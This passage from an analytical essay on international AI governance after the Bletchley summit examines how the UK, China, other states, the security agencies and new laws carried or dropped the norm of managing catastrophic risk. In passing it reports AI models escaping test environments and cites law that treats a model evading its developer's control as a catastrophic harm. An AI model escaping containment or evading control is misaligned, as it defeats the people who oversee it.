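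*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, is more critical of the institute, noting that its mandate changed twice in 15 months, that no legislation created it, and that it cannot compel disclosure or block a release it considers unsafe. These criticisms are fair, but the last two describe how ministers designed the institute in 2023, so they are evidence of shallow foundations rather than a later retreat. Three prime ministers from two parties kept the institute when a minister could have closed it without asking Parliament, which is good evidence of commitment.

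The return went much as the dormancy explanation predicts. The institute tested Mythos soon after its announcement, ministers wrote to businesses about the results, and in November the institute's directors prompted Burnham's appeal for international principles. But the prediction was wrong about obligations, because three years after Bletchley, Britain still had no law that would let officials stop a dangerous model, and Burnham's guardrails do not include one.

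### China

China is the hardest case to classify because nobody outside its government knows how far it ever accepted the norm. It signed at Bletchley but stayed out of the testing arrangement. It then declined the Seoul ministers' statement, which described severe risks in detail and gave governments a role in managing them, and later signed two texts that did neither. This record fits shallow adoption, in which a government signs when signing commits it to little, but it also fits a government that accepted the danger and disliked Western countries writing the rules.

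China's statements in forums where it has more control can help separate these explanations. IAPS reports that at New Delhi the vice-minister leading the Chinese delegation stressed China's own Global AI Governance Initiative and the benefits of open-source models, and did not mention the cooperation organisation China had announced the previous summer. "Security governance" also looks like a low priority in the Shanghai action plan of July 2026. But if the Chinese text uses *anquan*, the phrase could also cover safety, and an English reader cannot tell how much.

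The other predictions do not settle the matter either. China has not repudiated the Bletchley text. It has been adding institutions, including the safety body it announced around the Paris summit, so it had little to dismantle or preserve. Its emphasis on access to AI is compatible with managing catastrophic risk. On speed, the experts whom Tanner and colleagues describe could not agree whether the events of 2026 had changed minds in Beijing. Some Chinese scholars want a forum for frontier risk. Xue Lan and Yi Zeng co-wrote the February 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues, which argued for strengthening the summits. Chinese experts had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but support from experts is only indirect evidence about the state.

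### The wider group

Much of the world had no commitment to reverse. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred countries had joined none. Most of the governments that signed for the first time in Paris or New Delhi had never promised to manage catastrophic risk, so their signatures cannot be evidence of a reversal.

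Among the earlier signatories, members of the network of institutes come closest to dormancy. They kept their testing bodies and agreed joint guidance in 2026, fulfilling a plan in the Seoul ministers' statement to cooperate on testing guidelines. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. That description undervalues the guidance, but the paper is right that nothing obliges members to share results. The EU fits none of the three readings well, because it kept writing binding rules while the summits moved on to other topics.

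Shallow adoption describes most of the remaining signatories. They endorsed one text after another but set up no institutions of their own, and the events of 2026 have not yet led them to accept new obligations. Their best opportunity to do so was the UN dialogue in July, attended by delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. According to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, Secretary-General Guterres named four priorities there: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Governments mostly talked about access. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists the summary's recurring themes as digital divides, capacity, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation.

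Reversal requires a rival norm that conflicts with managing catastrophic risks, and wider access to AI does not. A health ministry can want cheap diagnostic tools and also want other governments to stop a model that helps people make pathogens. Countries without a frontier developer had little to do at home, so calling their adoption "shallow" is not a criticism, though hardly any of them publicly pressed the countries with frontier developers to manage the risks.

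### Did the norm become a matter of national security?

Governments may have kept the norm but changed their reason for it. If the new reason was national security, one would expect them to focus on weapons and cyberattacks, drop loss of control, move the work towards security agencies and share the results only with allies. American policy from June 2025 to the summer of 2026 fits this pattern very well. The commerce secretary's list for the testing centre omitted loss of control, and a year later Trump put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models to cover.

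This explanation fits Britain only in part. The institute put "security" in its name and works most closely with security partners, but it kept its research on loss of control and publishes much of what it finds. By autumn 2026 the explanation also fitted the United States less well, because models' escapes from test environments had put control back on the agenda.

Security was part of the norm early on. The director of GCHQ advised the British taskforce in 2023, and the Seoul ministers' first example of a severe risk was a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. The later shift to security narrowed the norm more than it replaced it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that the British renaming pushed civil society's concerns out of the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge its work. That is true for bias,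 but bias belonged to the older ethics principles and was never part of the duty to manage catastrophic risk.

The security explanation accounts best for the loss of cooperation. A government acting for national security has done its job once its own banks and laboratories are safe. Under the norm, it would also have to warn countries that have no testing body, but by late 2026 the American centre was not publishing even for its allies.

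### Did it move into law and company practice?

Governments may also have stopped pursuing the norm at the summits because they had found a better way to advance it, through regulation. The timing supports this explanation. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that September, both in the long gap between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

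California's law defines catastrophic risk, which no summit text does. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and come from a single incident in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, or face fines. The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

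Both overlap considerably with what companies promised in Seoul. This matters because Floridi accepts that his argument would fail if successive declarations turned out to make binding rules more likely. Companies wrote frameworks, partly to meet the Seoul deadline, and legislators then used those frameworks as a reference. This is the best example in this history of a voluntary text preparing the way for law, but the commitments involved were made by companies, not by governments to one another.

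The explanation does not fully account for what happened. European legislators had begun the AI Act before 2023 and might have regulated the largest models without any summit. California is not a sovereign state, and neither Congress nor Britain had passed an equivalent law by early December 2026. Company practice alone did not sustain the norm well, since the number of published frameworks stopped growing and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. In June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic was calling for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, which no company can arrange by itself.

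The order of events also doesn't fit a planned handover. French officials had widened the Paris agenda by May 2024, more than a year before either text existed. Part of the norm survived in new laws, but those laws don't explain why the summit hosts dropped it. They also don't replace the duty to cooperate, because California and the EU regulate the companies within their reach and don't have to share their findings with other governments, such as Kenya's.

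### How others have read the record

The summit texts support writers who see decline. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA after New Delhi, recalled the Bletchley agenda of testing and shared research and concluded that "that world has vanished". Bologa attributes the New Delhi declaration's broad support to its use of commons and playbooks, which create no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. This account of decline is accurate about the summits but much less accurate about governments, because British and American officials were testing models throughout, and the White House was writing an order on frontier models within months. Readers who follow only declarations, the most visible part of a norm, will conclude that it has disappeared while governments are still acting on it, and will be late to notice its return.

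Specialists had been just as angry about Paris. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes Stuart Russell, one of the scientists behind the 2023 pause letter, who called the statement's silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Campos and Touzet, writing for RUSI, more mildly described an "AI safety winter" that they thought might end. They hoped Britain and the EU would form a bloc to champion risk management, and pointed to promising early drafts of the EU's code. The code did turn out to matter, but their hopes for Britain rested partly on its refusal to sign in Paris, and were undercut when it signed in New Delhi. The winter eventually eased more because of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had done than because of any diplomatic bloc.

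A few days after the Paris summit, the forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted the return more simply, writing in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the vibes had shifted "and will shift again". He gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to get wrong, but he avoided treating the mood at the summit as permanent.

Chesterman argues that major reform of global institutions needs a crisis, as the League of Nations needed the First World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency needed Hiroshima. Chesterman allows for exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, and notes that worries about Mythos were starting to change governments' calculations in mid-2026. The theory fits the scale of the response fairly well, since breaches and escapes without mass casualties led to voluntary measures and a proposal for a compact. But the norm would be of little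 use if states acted on it only after a catastrophe.

Floridi's argument would make even that doubtful. Floridi argues that repeated urgent declarations without enforcement are like crying wolf, each one weakening the next, and that they may also do harm by giving people a false sense of protection. The point about false protection is persuasive, particularly for countries that have no testing body and might mistake the Bletchley text for a safeguard. The comparison to crying wolf fits the summits poorly. Their later texts were less urgent than the earlier ones, and Floridi wrongly describes the Paris statement as another pledge of historic cooperation on AI safety. When new evidence of danger arrived in 2026, the governments that had heard the most warnings were the quickest to act.

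Other writers welcomed the shift away from catastrophic risk. A commentary published by eTrade for all called the Paris statement "a leap forward" because it turned from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, innovation and the public good. It compared the prospects of AI safety organisations to those of professional fact-checkers after Meta dropped them. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a direct challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier summits, but also reported doubts about whether the declaration could change anything.

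These writers were right that most governments had other priorities, as the submissions to the UN dialogue later confirmed. They were wrong to treat the danger as remote. Fourteen months after the Paris summit, a model was so good at breaking into software that the US treasury secretary summoned the heads of the big banks. The comparison with fact-checkers also failed, at least in Britain, where the government's own safety testers got a larger budget. Countries that had wanted the summits to discuss access found that the most capable models were now hard to get for security reasons, so access and security could no longer be discussed separately.

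A different diagnosis puts the blame on how governments organised the summits. Velasco and colleagues had warned before Paris that rival forums were multiplying and that the series could lose its focus. They returned to the subject on 15 July 2026 in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, published by the Oxford Martin School. In this second assessment, Velasco and colleagues credit the series with wider participation and with naming hosts through 2028. They find that it still depends on informal structures, an improvised secretariat and agendas that each host sets for itself, and that this limits its long-term effect on policy. They recommend four changes:

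- two tracks of participation, so that a larger public event does not displace work on frontier AI;
- a more durable secretariat;
- an agenda that hosts coordinate from one summit to the next;
- technical meetings alongside the summits.

The threshold plan from Seoul is the best evidence for their view. Ministers had set a date for it, but that date fell at a summit with a different host and different interests, and nobody was responsible for following up. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* supports the diagnosis from the perspective of civil society, which can only react when it learns of each host and agenda late. Switzerland's role as the 2027 host, for example, was confirmed only in New Delhi.

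But a secretariat would follow its members' priorities. Most governments that made submissions to the UN put capacity-building first, and a coordinated agenda reflecting the wishes of 90 countries might have fixed the New Delhi priorities for years. Nor would a secretariat have kept Biden's order in force or persuaded Trump's officials to like multilateral bodies. The proposal for two tracks partly answers this, since a smaller group could keep frontier risk on its own agenda, but its members would still have to want it there. Chatham House considered a large summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and preferred to develop solutions in smaller settings first, then use the big gatherings to spread them. The institutes' testing guidance came about in roughly this way, and Britain hopes to use the G20 similarly.
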